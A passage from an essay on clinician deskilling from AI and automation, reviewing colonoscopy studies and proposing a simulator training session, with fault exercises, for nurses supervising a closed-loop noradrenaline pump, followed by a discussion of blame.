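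A fall of that size would matter, since patients with undetected adenomas miss the chance to have them removed. But the study was retrospective and not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and other changes at the centres could also have affected detection. The study also does not show why detection fell or whether it recovered. Doctors might have lost skill, or they might have paid less attention on days when the software was off. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) also urges caution about the result.

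A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors carried out 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. The table gives the share in which they found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more.

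| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors showed no lasting gain once the software was removed. The unadjusted results suggest that they kept part of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences make polyps more likely. Pedersen and colleagues had hoped that doctors would learn from the software, so this result was disappointing, though the trial did reassure those who feared that doctors would lose skill.

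The Norwegian result weakens the Polish finding but doesn't overturn it. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty interval is still consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The two studies also measured different things. The Polish figures count adenomas of any size, and Sánchez cites a trial in which AI helped doctors find more adenomas of 5 mm or less. If the smallest growths were the only ones doctors stopped noticing, the Norwegian measure would not show it.

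Colonoscopy studies may also underestimate how much skill clinicians lose with autonomous devices. The doctor still steers the camera and inspects the bowel while the software is on, and so keeps using much of the skill. A nurse with an autonomous pump may stop setting doses altogether. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) compared aids that took over different amounts of the spacecraft task. People had trouble returning to manual control after using the most highly automated aid.

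Practising manual control would therefore be prudent, even though the evidence of skill loss in medicine is mixed. The practice should include patients who respond unexpectedly. A supervisor who takes over from a failing device will often need a new strategy, and Bainbridge argued that operators devise new strategies from what they know about how the process can behave.

### A training session for a blood pressure pump

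The proposed training session covers a closed-loop pump that gives noradrenaline in intensive care. The pump reads blood pressure from a line in an artery and adjusts the dose to keep the average pressure at 65 mmHg. In the simulator, the real pump is connected to a computer model of a patient.

The session lasts about 90 minutes. The trainee also cares for a second patient, because people become complacent when other tasks need their attention. The exercises come in a different order each time, except that manual control is always last, and they are separated by quiet periods in which nothing is wrong. The trainer records unnecessary takeovers during these periods, because the pump would be useless if the course taught nurses to distrust every dose.

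A training session can simulate a silent sensor error in a pump that adjusts noradrenaline to keep blood pressure at 65 mmHg. The pressure sensor sits outside the body and has to be level with the heart. Somebody raises the bed and leaves the sensor 20 cm too low, so it reads about 15 mmHg too high. The pump reduces the noradrenaline until the reading returns to 65, when the true pressure is about 50. The patient appears to be recovering because the reading is normal and the dose is falling. The trainee can find the error by measuring the pressure with an arm cuff or by noticing where the sensor is. Later sessions should use a different fault, or nurses will learn only to check the sensor's height.

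**Saturated pump.** The patient's infection gets worse, and the pump steadily raises the dose to keep blood pressure at 65. When the dose reaches the pump's maximum, the pressure falls. The trainee should examine the patient and call a doctor while the dose is still rising. The dose at that moment, as a share of the maximum, is a useful measure of how early the trainee acted. If a nurse acts at 50%, the pump still has half its range left while the doctor is on the way.

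In the false-alarm exercise, a pump delivering noradrenaline reports a blocked line and stops, although the line is clear. The drug wears off within minutes, so the trainee has to check the line and restart the infusion quickly. Later in the session the line really does block. If the trainee responds more slowly or skips the check, they have learned from the false alarm to discount real ones, and the trainer should discuss this before the session ends.

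In an exercise on handover with missing information, a colleague plays the nurse going off duty and does not mention a doctor's order. The patient normally has high blood pressure, so the doctor has ordered a blood pressure target of 75, but the pump is still set to 65 and holds that pressure perfectly. The trainer records whether the trainee compares the pump's target with the doctor's order before accepting the patient.

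For the last 15 minutes of the simulation, automatic control is unavailable and the nurse sets the dose by hand. The simulated patient responds more weakly to noradrenaline than most patients, and their blood pressure drops when staff turn them over. The trainer measures how long the blood pressure stays between 60 and 70 mmHg, the largest overshoot and the number of dose changes, and compares them with the same nurse's earlier results.

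| Exercise | Main measure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent sensor error | Time to find the error, and whether the trainee can explain the readings | Berlin students missed fewer unannounced faults after similar training, but only on the same day |
| Saturated pump | Dose at first action, as a share of the maximum | The experiments described here did not test it |
| False alarm | Time to check the line and restart, and response to the later real alarm | The experiments described here did not test it, and it could do harm |
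| Handover | Whether the trainee checks the target against the order | The experiments described here did not test it |
| Manual control | Time in range compared with earlier sessions | Evidence of skill loss is mixed, and these studies did not test whether practice prevents it |

No study described here shows how often to repeat this training. Sánchez suggests that units using AI should regularly audit how well staff work without it, but acknowledges that the right interval is unknown. A reasonable starting point is to hold the whole session before a nurse first supervises the pump and every six months afterwards, with an extra 15 minutes of manual control halfway between sessions. Nurses would then practise manual control every three months, the period within which the Polish doctors' detection rate fell. In a unit with 100 nurses, this would take 350 nursing hours a year, plus the trainers'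 time. If scores hold steady between sessions, the unit can lengthen the interval.

If a software change alters the pump's alarms, its limits or what it does after a fault, nurses should have their next training session earlier than planned, because their previous sessions will not have covered the new behaviour.

### Does training shift the blame?

One objection to training is that it lets hospitals and manufacturers blame nurses for bad design. After an injury, a hospital can point out that the nurse was certified and had learned about the fault. The manufacturer also has less reason to fix a confusing screen if the course teaches people to work around it.

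Blame is already a practical concern. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. The doctors' regulator has also received referrals about misuse of AI. Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and "the system produced it" is not a good enough reason. An autonomous pump makes no recommendations, so a nurse following this advice could record only when they checked the pump or took over from it. If nobody noticed a problem, the record would be blank, which could look like negligence even if the pump had shown no sign of a problem.

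The evidence partly supports the objection. All the Berlin students had been explicitly warned, yet most of those who received only the warning missed the first silent fault, and most students in both groups accepted the wrong diagnosis. When most trained people make the same mistake, blaming it on one person's carelessness is unreasonable. A signed attendance sheet is even weaker evidence of carelessness, because it shows only that somebody warned the nurse.

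Dropping the training would not protect nurses. They would still be responsible for the patient, but they would be less likely to notice a fault and would have no practice in taking over. Manufacturers cannot design out every problem either. A better pump could compare the arterial reading with an arm cuff reading every hour and would probably catch a badly placed sensor, but it could not account for a doctor's order that nobody had entered.

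The session can reduce blame if the hospital treats the results as a test of the pump. One exercise is weak evidence of whether a particular nurse is reliable, because anyone can miss a single fault. But if 40 of a unit's 100 trained nurses fail to notice the low sensor, the hospital has strong evidence that the pump needs a cross-check, and should send that evidence to the manufacturer. It should also keep individual scores out of disciplinary files, since nurses who expect punishment have good reason to hide what confused them.

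If trained nurses regularly find a fault only after the simulated patient has come to harm, more training is unlikely to be enough, and the hospital should restrict the pump's use without waiting for a new design. The unit could require a cuff blood pressure measurement every hour, or use the pump only for patients whose nurse has no one else to look after.
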